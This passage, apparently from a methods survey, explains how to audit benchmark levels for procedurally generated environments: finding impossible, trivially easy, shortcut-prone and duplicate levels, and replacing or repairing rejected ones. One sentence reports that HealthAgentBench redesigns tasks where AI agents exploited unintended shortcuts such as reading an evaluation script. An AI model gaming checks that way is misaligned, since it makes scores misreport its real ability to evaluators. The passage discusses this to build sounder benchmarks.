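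Players could restart a level after failing or getting stuck, and restarts don't count among the five playthroughs, so the record understates how often people failed. Getting any food counts as a success. This makes little difference in 18 of the tasks, where almost every level has a single piece of food. But levels in the "gather" and "survive" tasks have several pieces, so a player can succeed even if some of the food is out of reach. If the audit used the same definition, a success on one of these 100 levels doesn't show that a player can reach all the food.

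### The 30 levels with problems

During the test, players reported levels that seemed impossible or extremely hard. When Albrecht and colleagues followed up the reports, they found 30 levels with a problem of some kind, 3% of the original set:

| What happened | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| One of two bugs affected the level | 4 |
| Nobody succeeded at first, but somebody did once more people had tried | 20 |
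| Nobody ever succeeded, and the researchers judged the level very difficult | 5 |
| Nobody ever succeeded, and the researchers judged the level impossible | 1 |

The impossible level belonged to the "fight" task, in which a predator guards the food. The terrain was so jagged that the generator had put the fruit where no player could reach it. Albrecht and colleagues replaced this level, along with the five very difficult ones and the four with bugs, and kept the 20 that somebody had completed.

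For nine of those 20 levels, the person who succeeded needed several attempts. That could be a problem for a test in which agents see each level once, because a player on a third attempt already knows where the food is. Albrecht and colleagues think these levels took several attempts because they were hard to execute, not because players needed that knowledge. They think a skilled enough player could have completed them on the first attempt, but they didn't have enough participants to check. Either way, the levels are possible, because people completed them.

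The paper lists the problem levels by task, seed and difficulty. According to the caption there are 30, but the list appears to have only 29 rows. It includes all ten replaced levels and 19 of the 20 that players eventually completed, so the missing row must be a level that players completed. The omission doesn't change any of the conclusions.

Apart from the four levels with bugs, the list contains 25 levels. Of these, 18 have the maximum difficulty of 1, which only about a fifth of the levels in each task have, and none has a difficulty below 0.74. The four tasks that combine several skills account for 18 of the 25, or 9% of their 200 levels, compared with 0.9% of the 800 levels in the basic tasks. We would expect this pattern if most of the 25 levels were hard rather than broken. But it is only suggestive, because in several tasks a higher difficulty also makes the terrain more mountainous,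 which probably makes unreachable food more common too.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that 0.1% of the levels were impossible, but their evidence shows only that, setting aside the levels with bugs, between 1 and 6 of the original 1,000 were impossible (0.1% to 0.6%). They describe the five other levels that nobody completed as "merely very difficult", but they report no successful playthrough of any of them. Their judgement is informed, because they can log the exact position of every object. But all five levels come from tasks with a series of obstacles (three from "find", one from "gather" and one from "navigate"), and inspecting the terrain can reveal a route without showing that a player has time to complete it. In the terms used here, these five levels are unsolved.

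### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose each player has the same probability $q$ of completing a level, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ players fail is

$$P(\text{no success}) = (1-q)^n.$$

The probability that all players fail is 1 for an impossible level, where $q = 0$, but it can also be large for a hard level. If one player in ten can complete the level, five players will all fail 59% of the time.

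The same formula gives an upper limit on $q$ after a run of failures. The 95% limit is the value at which so many failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Players, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit on $q$ | Chance of this result if $q$ is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
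| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1% | almost none |

For larger $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$. Five failures are compatible with a level that nearly half of all players could complete, and ten with one that a quarter could complete. More failures lower the limit but never bring it to zero, so no number of failed attempts can prove a level impossible.

A large held-out set will also contain levels that go unsolved by chance. If half of all players would fail each of 100 levels, and five players try each one, about three levels will go unsolved. The limits in the table apply to a level chosen in advance, and are less reliable for one the designers noticed because everyone had failed it.

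Avalon shows how much difficulty can vary within one set. In the first round, 26 levels had no successes. If players had the average success rate of 84% on every level, five players would all fail about one level in 10,000, and the expected number of such levels in the whole set would be 0.1. Players later completed 20 of the 26, so most were hard but possible. If the researchers had stopped after the first round and counted every unsolved level as impossible, they would have reported a rate of 2.6%, when the true rate was at most 0.6%.

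The formula assumes that each attempt comes from a different, randomly chosen player. Repeated attempts by the same people provide less information. Suppose 10% of people can complete a level every time and the rest never can. Ten attempts by ten people will all fail with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, while ten attempts by two people will all fail with probability $0.9^2$, or 81%. This matters for Avalon because two participants played almost all the levels, while most played around 200. Albrecht and colleagues also don't report how many further attempts people made on the six levels that nobody completed, so readers can't calculate a limit for those levels.

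Even a correct limit applies only to the kind of people who took part. A level that 1% of volunteers could complete after three hours of practice might be easy for a professional player or a well-trained agent.

Avalon needed five players on every level because it scores agents relative to the average human result on each level. A designer who only wanted to find impossible levels could do so more efficiently by stopping play on each level after its first success and saving the remaining attempts for levels without one. At Avalon's average success rate, most levels would need only one or two attempts.

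### ARC-AGI-3's pass mark

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark whose environments are selected based on people's success at playing them. Each environment is a small turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Developers in the foundation's own studio design each environment by hand, as a series of levels that get harder. They also supply recordings of winning play as part of the automated tests, so by the time the public sees an environment, there is little doubt that it can be completed. It is still unknown whether people new to the game can work it out.

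Ten members of the public try each environment. The foundation considers it for the benchmark only if at least two of them independently complete every level the first time they play the game. Otherwise, the environment goes back to its developer.

With $q$ now standing for the share of the public who can complete an environment, the probability that it passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - (1-q)^{10} - 10\,q\,(1-q)^9.$$

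An environment that half of all people can complete passes 99% of the time. If one person in five can complete it, it passes 62% of the time, and if one in ten can, it passes 26% of the time. The rule therefore rejects many environments that are possible but hard. The foundation intends this because it wants environments that are "easy for humans". One success would be enough to show that an environment is possible, and a second makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

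The rule also doesn't show that a typical person can solve every environment. The foundation concludes that humans can solve 100% of the environments, which means that at least two people solved each one, and six or more solved many of them. If exactly two out of ten people solve an environment, the share of the public who could solve it may be as low as 4%, at the same level of confidence as before.

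The conditions of the test explain some of the failures. Each participant came to a test centre in San Francisco for a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment solved. The supervisors asked people to finish an attempt after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. But half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, so many people must have given up long before they ran out of time. Because each solved environment earned $5, moving on to an easier one could be sensible. The foundation excluded the sessions of some participants who rushed through many games with little effort. Failures of this kind are poor evidence of whether an environment can be solved, and a rule that requires successes avoids the need to interpret them.

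In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate environments, an average of seven per candidate rather than ten. The average may be lower because the foundation counts only attempts of more than 30 actions, or because some candidates did not go through the full test. The finished benchmark has 135 environments. The recorded play totaled 428 hours, or about an hour per candidate, compared with 13 minutes per level for Avalon. Neither approach would be practical for a benchmark that draws a new level for every episode. Human testing needs a fixed set, and a generator that has passed such a test on 1,000 levels may still produce an impossible one next.

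### Letting trained agents decide

Agents can play far more levels than people can, and running them takes few resources. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) used agents to sort levels for simulated four-legged robots. Eight parameters, including slope, stair height and gap width, determine a level's terrain, and a seed fixes the remaining details. The robot receives commands for how fast to walk and turn. It succeeds if it never falls and ends the episode at least a set distance from its starting point.

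The study compares 14 curricula, or ways of choosing the levels a robot trains on. For each of five robot models, Gilewicz and colleagues trained five agents with each curriculum, for a total of 70 agents per robot. They tested all of them on the same 2,048 levels, drawn at random from the full range of terrain. Each agent played every level in two separate passes of four episodes each. A level counts as solvable if any of the 70 agents succeeds in any episode of one pass, which includes 280 attempts at each level.

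The researchers then use the other pass to score the agents on the solvable levels. They repeat the calculation with the two passes swapped and average the results. Using the same episodes for both purposes would inflate the scores, because a lucky success would both mark a level as solvable and raise the agent's score on it. Suppose a single agent has a 10% chance of success on every level and plays each one four times. It succeeds at least once on 34% of the levels. On those levels, its average success rate is 29% in the same four episodes but 10% in four new ones.

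The table below shows, for four of the robots, the scores of the curriculum with the best results on all levels. The last column divides one score by the other to give the approximate share of levels that counted as solvable.

| Robot | Success on all levels | Success on solvable levels | Share counted as solvable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W01-TEK | 43.5% | 44.4% | 98% |
| Go1 | 19.1% | 21.4% | 89% |
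| Barkour vB | 5.0% | 8.8% | 57% |
| Go2 | 4.4% | 8.6% | 51% |

Leaving out the unsolved levels hardly changes the score for W01-TEK, whose abilities the researchers used to set the range of terrain, but it nearly doubles the score for Go2.

### What changes when the agents change

This procedure is open to the objection that its results depend on the agents as much as on the levels. Gilewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the set of solvable levels depends on which runs they evaluated, and they compare only agents for the same robot.

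Suppose that out of 100 levels, agent A completes 40 and agent B completes 30, and 20 of these are the same levels. Together they have solved 50, so A scores 80% on the solvable levels and B scores 60%. Agent C then completes 45 levels, 30 of them new. The solvable set grows to 80 levels, so A's score falls to 50% and B's to 37.5%, although neither the levels nor the two agents have changed. A still ranks above B because both totals are divided by the same number. The procedure can therefore rank agents that played the same levels, but readers can't compare percentages from two papers that used different collections of agents. Publishing a fixed list of solvable levels would make the percentages comparable, but new agents would get no credit for completing levels outside the list.

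The more serious question is whether the unsolved levels are impossible, or whether the 70 agents all failed for the same avoidable reason. The agents share one network design and one learning algorithm, and none of them can see the ground. On Go2, no curriculum produced agents that could cross gaps reliably, even though the gaps in these levels are at most 6 cm wide before scaling to the robot's size. An agent that could see a gap might step over it. If the 280 attempts were independent, 280 failures would put the limit on $q$ at about 1%, much lower than any group of human testers could provide. But that limit applies only to agents of this type, and it would be the same if a shared, avoidable flaw caused every failure.

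Several findings suggest that the robots' training accounts for part of the low share on Go2. Some of the Go2 agents never learned to walk. The commands also cause failures. Because they include turns, even a robot that followed them perfectly would end up far enough from its starting point on only about 70% of Go2's levels. Still, Gilewicz and colleagues note that a robot's build affects how many levels it can solve, whatever the curriculum. Their results don't separate levels that are physically impossible for Go2 from levels that these agents haven't learned to handle.

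Avalon directly tests the objection, because both people and agents played its levels. In the "throw" task, the player has to kill an animal with a rock and eat it. Every baseline agent that Albrecht and colleagues trained had an average score of 0.000 on this task, including one trained for ten times as long as the others. Yet people completed every "throw" level except one, which was among the 30 levels with problems because of a bug. Keeping only the levels that the agents could solve would have removed all 50 "throw" levels from the benchmark, and with them the skill on which the agents had the most to learn.

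Agents' successes don't have this weakness, so designers can combine them with people's successes and use human testers for the levels that no agent has completed.

The same rule does less harm in training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing levels that an agent can still learn from. It estimates the agent's regret on a level by comparing the best return that seemed within reach during an episode with the return the agent went on to get. The estimate relies on the agent's predictions, which can be too optimistic. If the agent expects to reach a goal that is walled off, the impossible level gets a high regret estimate and seems well suited to training. Mead and colleagues therefore multiply the estimate by a factor $\hat{C}$, which is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and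 1 otherwise. They call a level with $\hat{C} = 0$ "approximately unsolvable".

This also gives a score of zero to possible levels that are slightly beyond the agent's ability. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use keys gets no encouragement to practise on mazes with locked doors until it happens to solve one. That doesn't seem to have held the agents back much in the experiments. In 13-by-13 mazes with a key and a door, the new regret estimate gave better results than the two older ones the study compared it with. A mistake in training is also temporary, because an agent that improves may solve a similar level later, and $\hat{C}$ will then be 1. A level wrongly removed from a held-out set, however, is usually not put back.

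Mead and colleagues justify the approximation by saying that it is often impractical to determine exactly whether a level in a complex environment can be solved. But their mazes are small enough for an exhaustive search over the player's position and the state of the key and door. This search would show how many of the levels that scored zero were impossible and how many the agent just hadn't learned to solve.

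## Finding levels that are too easy or repeated

Avalon's audit started from complaints about levels that players could not finish. Players rarely complain about levels they have won, so designers need other ways to find levels that inflate an agent's score.

A level is degenerate if an agent can complete it without the skill the designers want to test. In the simplest case, the agent can complete it by pressing buttons at random or doing nothing. A level with a shortcut requires some skill, but not the intended one. A duplicate may be a good test on its own, but it repeats another held-out level, or a training level whose solution the agent may have memorised.

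### Doing nothing

The check that takes the least effort is to start the level and do nothing. If the game is deterministic, one run per level is enough. *Kinetix* (2024) describes a benchmark of physics tasks built from random shapes, motors and thrusters, where a level can solve itself if the objects happen to fall into place. The generator runs each new level with all motors and thrusters off, and discards the level if this solves it. It has no such check for impossible levels, which the paper describes as largely intractable to identify. The training method is meant to filter those out.

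*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examines τ-bench, which tests whether language-model agents can serve airline and retail customers while following company rules. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some of these tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is then an unchanged database, which an idle agent also produces.

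Knowing when to refuse is part of the job, so it would be wrong to discard every task that an idle agent passes. The marking should instead also require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer that no refund is possible. Until then, readers need to see the idle agent's score beside the others. An idle agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that passes 50% is only 12 points better than doing nothing, out of a possible 62.

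Albrecht and colleagues make this kind of comparison in Avalon by setting a random agent's score to 0 and the average human's to 1. This corrects the average, but doesn't show on which levels the random agent scored its points.

### The chance of winning at random

Goadrich and Droscha consider a puzzle uninteresting if random moves can solve it, and subtract a random player's success rate from a solver's. For BoxOff boards made with their L-shaped tiles, the difference is 62 percentage points on the smaller board and 50 on the larger one. These figures describe the generator as a whole, but to accept or reject a particular level, a designer needs to know how likely a random player is to win it.

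*ARC-AGI-3* describes an automated procedure for finding levels that are too easy, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses alongside its human tests. A program first plays each environment at random for up to 50,000 steps, to check that it can't beat a level by accident. It then plays for up to 1,000,000 steps and must not beat any level except the tutorial. In a third run, also of 1,000,000 steps, it plays all the levels to expose crashes, invalid frames and other rare defects.

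Next, the program builds a graph of the states a player can reach. It resets the level, lists the valid actions, and tries them one at a time. Each action leads to a state, which the program identifies by a hash, a short code computed from the picture on the screen and the game's hidden variables. If the hash is new, the program adds the state to the graph. Otherwise, it draws an arrow to the existing state, so different routes to the same state merge. It marks winning states and continues until it has explored everything or reached a limit on steps, time, or the size of the graph.

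The chance of a random win then follows from a set of linear equations. Let $w(s)$ be the probability that a random player in state $s$ goes on to win. It is 1 in a winning state and 0 in a losing one, and in any other state it is the average over the available actions $A(s)$:

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{|A(s)|}\sum_{a \in A(s)} w(s_a),$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Take a corridor of four cells: a deadly pit, the start, an empty cell and the goal. A random player moves left or right with equal probability, so

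$$w_{\text{start}} = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12\, w_{\text{empty}}, \qquad w_{\text{empty}} = \tfrac12\, w_{\text{start}} + \tfrac12 \cdot 1,$$

which gives $w_{\text{start}} = 1/3$. The player can go back and forth between the two middle cells any number of times, so the number of possible games is infinite, but merging reduces them to four states. If the pit were a wall, a random player with unlimited time would always win in the end. With a step limit, the state must therefore include the number of steps left.

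When the graph is too large to complete, the program can still put bounds on the probability that a random player wins. It can count every unexplored state as a loss to get a lower bound, then as a win to get an upper bound. The two bounds differ by the chance that a random player reaches the unexplored part of the graph.

The foundation accepts a level if a random player wins it no more than once in 10,000 tries. A random player's chance of winning the first level of the environment ls20 is exactly 1 in 355, far above this limit. But the first level of each environment is a tutorial, made easy on purpose because the player gets no instructions. The foundation accepts that random play will sometimes win it. This exception presumably covers the 50,000-step run too. If a game lasts 100 steps, that run contains 500 games, and a random player would have a 76% chance of winning a 1-in-355 level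 at least once.

### What sampling alone would take

Without the graph, the foundation would have to rely on a long run of games without a win. The 95% upper limit on the win rate after $n$ failures is about $3/n$, so it would take about 30,000 failures to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 100 steps per game, that is three million steps, or 50 minutes on an engine that just meets the foundation's target of 1,000 frames a second. The million-step run would contain only 10,000 such games, and a level with a win rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through it without a win 37% of the time. Sampling would also reject some good levels, and a complete graph avoids both errors. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, for example, there is a 78% chance of at least one win in 30,000 games.

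The limit should be stricter when an agent gets more tries. A 1-in-355 chance of a lucky win hardly matters in a single game, but over 40 games the chance of at least one lucky win rises to 11%. If the chance per game is 1 in 10,000, it rises to only 0.4%.

Scores can be misleading without a random baseline. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) let a random agent take 4,000 actions in each of six preview games, which have 52 levels in total. Over five runs, it solved a median of six levels in the three private games and three in the public ones. Since there were only three private games, at least three of the six private levels it solved were not tutorials. The best entry based on a language model, which used GPT-4.1 to write code for playing the games, solved five private levels with about the same number of actions. Without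 the random baseline, that result might look like a partial understanding of the games. The study covered only preview games, so it doesn't show how many levels of the finished benchmark random play can beat.

The result also depends on which actions the random player chooses from. In some games the player can click any of 4,096 cells, most of which do nothing. When Rudakov and colleagues had their agent click randomly on distinct coloured shapes instead, it solved five levels of one public game and two of another. Suppose winning takes two correct clicks in a row, each on a particular one of ten single-cell objects. The chance of winning is about 1 in 17 million for a player who clicks random cells, compared with 1 in 100 for one who clicks random objects. A level can therefore pass a test against a player who clicks random cells and still be easy for an agent that knows only where the objects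 are.

Systematic search solves even more levels. The full method of Rudakov and colleagues keeps a graph of the states it has visited and heads for the nearest untried action. It learns nothing about the rules, but it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in eight hours. *ARC-AGI-3* gives such play a lower score. An agent that takes five times as many actions as the human baseline, roughly the point at which the foundation stops a run, scores $(1/5)^2$, or 4%, for the level. In an environment with five levels, the tutorial counts for 1/15 of the score, so completing it at that pace adds 0.27 percentage points.

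### Shortcuts

Random play rarely finds a shortcut that takes several deliberate steps. A more direct test is to remove the need for the intended skill from the options available to the player and check whether the level can still be solved. For a level with a key and a locked door, a designer can treat the door as a wall and run a flood fill. If the fill reaches the goal, the player doesn't need the key. This check was too strict as a test of solvability, but it works for finding levels that don't require the intended skill. In Avalon's bridge task, the designer could similarly make the log impossible to move.

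Another test uses a scripted player that follows the suspected shortcut. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses mazes in which a mouse collects keys to open as many chests as possible. An agent might instead learn to collect keys for their own sake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, this makes little difference because every key is useful. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent wastes time on keys it doesn't need. The paper calls levels that expose the difference "distinguishing". Its generator makes them by setting the numbers of keys and chests. It also places walls at random, which may cut off some keys or chests, so the paper claims only that most of the levels are distinguishing. Running a key-collecting player on each level and comparing its result with the best possible one would show which levels are distinguishing.

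Both tests require the designer to suspect a particular shortcut. To find unexpected ones, the designer has to look at how agents win. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) describes a suite of 75 healthcare tasks. Several leading models attempt each task before it is added to the suite. The researchers then read the transcripts, with help from a language model, and redesign any task where an agent found an unintended shortcut, such as an evaluation script that the agent could read.

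Watching agents also exposed a shortcut in Avalon's "open" task, where the agent is supposed to lift a door's latch by moving its hand. Albrecht and colleagues saw agents learn to grab the latch and jump, which opened doors reliably without any sign that the agents understood how doors work. Removing individual levels wouldn't help, because the trick exploits the game's physics. The designers would have to change the latch or accept jumping as a solution. Accepting it would be reasonable if "open" is only meant to test whether an agent can get through a door. Even with this trick, the agents' average scores on the task were only between 0.06 and 0.13, where the average human scores 1.

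### When an easy level is legitimate

Several of Avalon's tasks require very little at the lowest difficulty. The "climb" levels have a low cliff with a wide path up it. In the easiest "stack" level, the blocks are already in place and the agent only has to jump on them. In "bridge", the agent is meant to lay a log across a chasm, but at low difficulties the log is sometimes already there.

A low cliff still has to be climbed, so it is a fair starting point for a scale of climbing ability, but a chasm that already has a log across it tests walking instead of bridge-building. Such a level is useful in training because an agent that has never reached food has nothing to learn from. Avalon's agents did no better than random play when their training did not start with easy levels. In a held-out set, the level separates agents that can cross a finished bridge from agents that can't. It becomes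 a fault when its result is included in an average that readers take as a measure of bridge-building.

Levels that need no bridge-building could account for much of the baseline agents' score on "bridge". Four fifths of the 50 levels are spread evenly over the difficulty range, so about four have a difficulty below 0.1. The agents scored between 0.05 and 0.12, roughly what they would get by completing two to six levels as well as a person does. Checking this would require a breakdown of scores by difficulty or a list of the levels that start with the log in place. Albrecht and colleagues suspect a similar effect in "open" and "avoid", where they attribute the agents' apparent success to forgiving levels at low difficulty.

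*HealthAgentBench* discards a whole category if every agent passes every task in it, but keeps individual tasks that all agents pass. Such a task adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and a weaker agent may still fail it later.

A stricter approach is to keep only levels that defeat a trained agent. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) made its medium-difficulty set of Sokoban levels this way. Its researchers trained an agent until it solved about 95% of ordinary levels, then generated new levels and kept those it failed ten times. This works because the Sokoban generator plays backwards from a solved position, so every level has a solution. If a generator sometimes made impossible levels, the filter would keep those too. For example, if the agent failed 5% of all levels and 1% of all levels were impossible, a fifth of the levels kept would be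 impossible.

### Finding duplicates

Different seeds don't guarantee different levels. Suppose a generator for a small grid world draws one straight wall in one of six positions, with a gap in one of seven cells. It can make only 42 levels, so a held-out set of 1,000 seeds would contain each about 24 times. *Leveraging weights signals* relies on different seeds to keep its MiniGrid test levels separate from the training levels. Whether this is enough depends on how many distinct levels the generator can make. If it has $N$ equally likely levels, $m$ training levels and $n$ test levels will produce about $mn/N$ matching pairs. With 500 training levels, 1,000 test levels and $10^8$ possible levels, the expected number of matching pairs is 0.005. Real generators make some levels more often than others, which raises this number.

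Hashing finds exact repeats quickly. A program computes a hash of each level's map rather than its seed, stores the hashes in a table and looks up each new level there, which avoids comparing every pair of levels. To find levels that differ only by rotation or reflection, it first has to normalise them. These two maps look different:

```
Level A    Level B
S..        G#S
##.        .#.
G..        ...
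```

Level B is level A after a quarter turn. A square map has eight versions under rotation and reflection. The program writes each version as a line of text and keeps the one that comes first in character order. For both maps this is `....#.G#S`, so they get the same hash. Names and colours need similar treatment. For example, a red key may open a red door in one level, and a blue key may open a blue door in another. If the program numbers colours in order of appearance, red and blue both become colour 1.

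Designers should normalise away only the differences that don't matter in the game. Turning a platform level upside down changes how it plays, because of gravity. Even in a maze, an agent that has memorised one level may fail on a rotated copy, so having a rotated copy of a test level in the training set helps the agent less than having an exact one. Levels that merely look alike are not duplicates, because Bazzaz and Cooper found that replacing one tile can make a solvable level impossible.

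*An investigation of model-free planning* used hashing to avoid repeated Sokoban levels and generated its medium levels afresh instead of taking them from the easy set. The two sets still share 120 levels. That is a tiny fraction of the easy set, which has at least 900,000 levels, but it shows that designers need to compare hashes between sets as well as within them.

Deleting repeats from a held-out set can change its distribution. If the generator produces one level much more often than others, a faithful sample will contain it several times. But 1,000 levels with only 42 distinct maps provide far less information than 1,000 distinct levels would, so the designers should report both the total and the number of distinct maps.

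### How overlap raises a score

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the held-out levels also appeared in training, and the agent does as well on them as on its other training levels. Its expected score is then

$$(1-f)\,R_{\text{new}} + f\,R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{new}} + f \cdot \text{Gap},$$

so the overlap adds $f$ times the generalisation gap. *An investigation of model-free planning* reports the gap for two networks that trained on the same 10,000 Sokoban levels. It was 6.5 percentage points for the larger network and 33.5 for the smaller one. An overlap of 10% would add 0.65 points to the larger network's score and 3.35 to the smaller one's. The network that generalises worse gets the larger bonus, so overlap can narrow a real difference between agents or even reverse their order.

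Large training sets reduce the problem because they shrink the gap between training and test performance. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) finds that in MiniGrid tasks the gap closes after training on 1,000 levels, less than a tenth of what Procgen games need. But a small gap can also result from overlap between the training and test levels. An agent that trains on 1,000 seeds from the generator with 42 levels will almost certainly have seen every test level, and its gap will be zero even if it has memorised them all. Counting the distinct levels shows whether this has happened.

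Published data can also create overlap between training and test levels. Avalon's recordings of human play use the 1,000 levels of its held-out set. Albrecht and colleagues advise against testing an agent on that set after training it to imitate the recordings, and suggest generating new test levels instead.

Hashing doesn't detect levels that look different but are solved the same way. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test for this based on program length. Two environments are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation also deliberately makes its private environments unlike the public ones. It suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on large numbers of tasks resembling those in its two earlier benchmarks, whose private tasks were not on the web. As evidence, it cites a reasoning transcript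 in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

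## Replacing, repairing or excluding rejected levels

A designer who rejects a held-out level can draw a replacement from the whole generator, draw one with the same factor values, edit the level until it passes the check, or keep it in the set but leave it out of the score. The choice affects which levels remain, and the same agent can score several points higher under one option than under another.

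### How redrawing changes the mixture

Drawing levels until one passes a check is a form of rejection sampling. The resulting levels no longer follow the generator's distribution $p(c)$. They follow the conditional distribution $p(c \mid \text{pass})$, in which rejected levels have probability zero and all others become more likely by the same factor. If levels with different factor values pass at different rates, their proportions change too. With $a(f)$ for the share of levels with factor value $f$ that pass,

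$$p(f \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(f)\,a(f)}{\sum_{f'} p(f')\,a(f')},$$

so any value with a below-average pass rate becomes rarer.

A generator might make open and dense levels equally often, with every open level solvable but only 60% of the dense ones. A sample of 100 levels would contain about 20 impossible levels, all dense. If the designer replaces these with solvable levels drawn from the whole generator, the expected share of dense levels falls from 50% to $0.3/(0.5+0.3)$, or 37.5%. The table shows the expected results for an agent that completes 90% of open levels and 50% of solvable dense ones.

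| Treatment of the 20 impossible levels | Levels scored | Share of dense levels | Agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redraw from the whole generator | 100 | 37.5% | 75% |
| Redraw dense levels only | 100 | 50% | 70% |
| Repair | 100 | 50% | depends on the repairs |
| Leave out of the score | 80 | 37.5% | 75% |

Excluding rejected levels changes the mixture in the same way as redrawing from the whole generator, and it also leaves fewer levels to score. A designer can still restore the even split by scoring open and dense levels separately and averaging the two scores.

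The 75% figure is correct if the target distribution is all the solvable levels this generator makes, of which 37.5% are dense. If the designers chose an even split because they care equally about both kinds, 70% is correct, and they should redraw within each kind. Problems arise when they report an even split but redraw from the whole generator without noticing that this changes the split.

Redrawing within a kind preserves only the factors that the designer holds fixed. The dense levels that pass probably have fewer walls, on average, than the ones that fail, so the dense half of the new set is less dense than before. Holding the number of walls fixed too would help, but some wall counts may have no solvable levels, and the program would then keep drawing forever. It therefore needs a limit on the number of draws, and the designers need to report which wall counts they excluded.

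The distortion can be large when few levels pass. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) studies training problems that each combine a level with a task of one or more steps. When its generator draws the level and the task independently, only 3–4% of the combinations are solvable, so finding a solvable one takes 25 to 33 draws on average. Long tasks will usually be rejected most often. If each step had a 50% chance of being possible in a given level, and tasks of one to five steps were equally common, redrawing would raise the share of one-step tasks from 20% to 52% and cut the share of five-step tasks from 20% to 3%. When the generator instead chooses the task to suit the level, about 85% of the combinations are solvable.

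*Improving Conditional Level Generation using Automated Validation in Match-3 Games* (Villanueva Aylagas, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2024) describes a real dataset with this problem. In the game, the player swaps coloured tiles to line up three or more of the same colour, and has 20 moves to clear 60 red ones. A scripted bot played each level 30 times. Based on the median number of moves it needed, only 46% of the levels were valid, and very few of these had small boards, which offer fewer possible swaps. Rejecting the invalid levels would therefore leave few small boards in a test set. Redrawing small boards until they were valid would keep up their number, but would favour unusually easy layouts. The designers could also allow more moves on small boards, which would change the test but wouldn't remove any levels, since almost any layout is solvable with enough moves.

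### Avalon's ten replacements

To replace the four Avalon levels affected by bugs, Albrecht and colleagues increased the seed and kept the same difficulty. They don't say whether they also kept the same difficulty when replacing the impossible level and the five very difficult ones.

Avalon's generators derive all the factors of a task from its difficulty, so a replacement level generated at the same difficulty preserves much of the original, but not everything. Two of the levels with bugs were "eat" levels at difficulty 0.5, the setting the researchers used for levels they added so that every type of food would appear. A new seed at that difficulty could produce a different food unless the researchers also specified the food.

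Replacing the buggy levels shouldn't have introduced much bias, because once the researchers fixed the bugs, the generator could make sound levels of the same kind. Removing the impossible level is also easy to defend. Removing the five very difficult levels is more questionable, because the researchers rejected them based on the players' results, not a known fault in the levels.

Three of the five removed levels came from the "find" task, in which the player has to search for food that isn't visible from the start and overcome several obstacles to reach it. Ten of the task's 50 levels had the maximum difficulty, including all three that were removed. If players succeeded in 80% of their attempts at the other seven, and did equally well on three replacements of the same difficulty, their reported success rate at maximum difficulty would be 80%. On the original ten it would have been 56%.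 Ten levels are too few to estimate precisely how often the generator makes levels that no one in such a group would complete, since three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

One argument for removing the levels is that Avalon's scores are relative to human performance. If a benchmark divides an agent's result on each level by the average human result, it can't score a level on which every human got zero. *ARC-AGI-3* has a similar constraint, because it compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, and a level that nobody finished has no baseline. This argument is weaker for Avalon, because although Albrecht and colleagues average the human scores on each level, they set the human average to 1 for a whole task. The 47 other "find" levels would therefore have provided a usable average.

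Keeping the three levels would not have changed the normalised score of an agent that also failed them. The agent's average and the human average would both be 47/50 of their values without those levels, so the ratio would stay the same. Keeping the levels would matter only for an agent that could complete at least one of them. The baseline agents of 2022 scored at most 0.015 on "find", so the choice would hardly have affected their results.

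A better argument for removing the five levels is that nobody has a witness for any of them. If one is impossible after all, every future agent would lose a point for failing a level that cannot be solved.

The argument against removing levels that no player solved is that the set then represents only the levels these players solved, rather than all the solvable levels the generator makes. By the earlier formula for a run of failures, a level that only one person in ten can complete has a 41% chance of staying in the set if five players try it, and an 88% chance if 20 do. The difficulty of the final set therefore depends partly on how many players the researchers could recruit. The set also leaves out the levels on which an agent could show that it was better than all of the players.

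A set of levels chosen by somebody's successes or failures can still be useful if the rule is clear. Unlike Avalon, which kept levels that people had completed, *An investigation of model-free planning* chose its hard Sokoban levels from those a network failed to solve. The network was trained until it solved about 85% of a mixture of easy and medium levels, and the hard set is the first 3,332 levels from a separate medium set that it failed to solve in ten attempts. These levels are clearly not typical of Sokoban. Avalon's designers could have listed the five very difficult levels separately as unsolved and left them out of the main score. The main set would still contain only levels that people had completed, and an agent that completed one of the five would show that the level is possible.

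### Repairing a level

Many rejected levels are nearly right. *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) uses a solver to make levels for a simplified *Zelda* game playable with as little editing as possible. The levels come from a neural network trained on 50 human-made examples.

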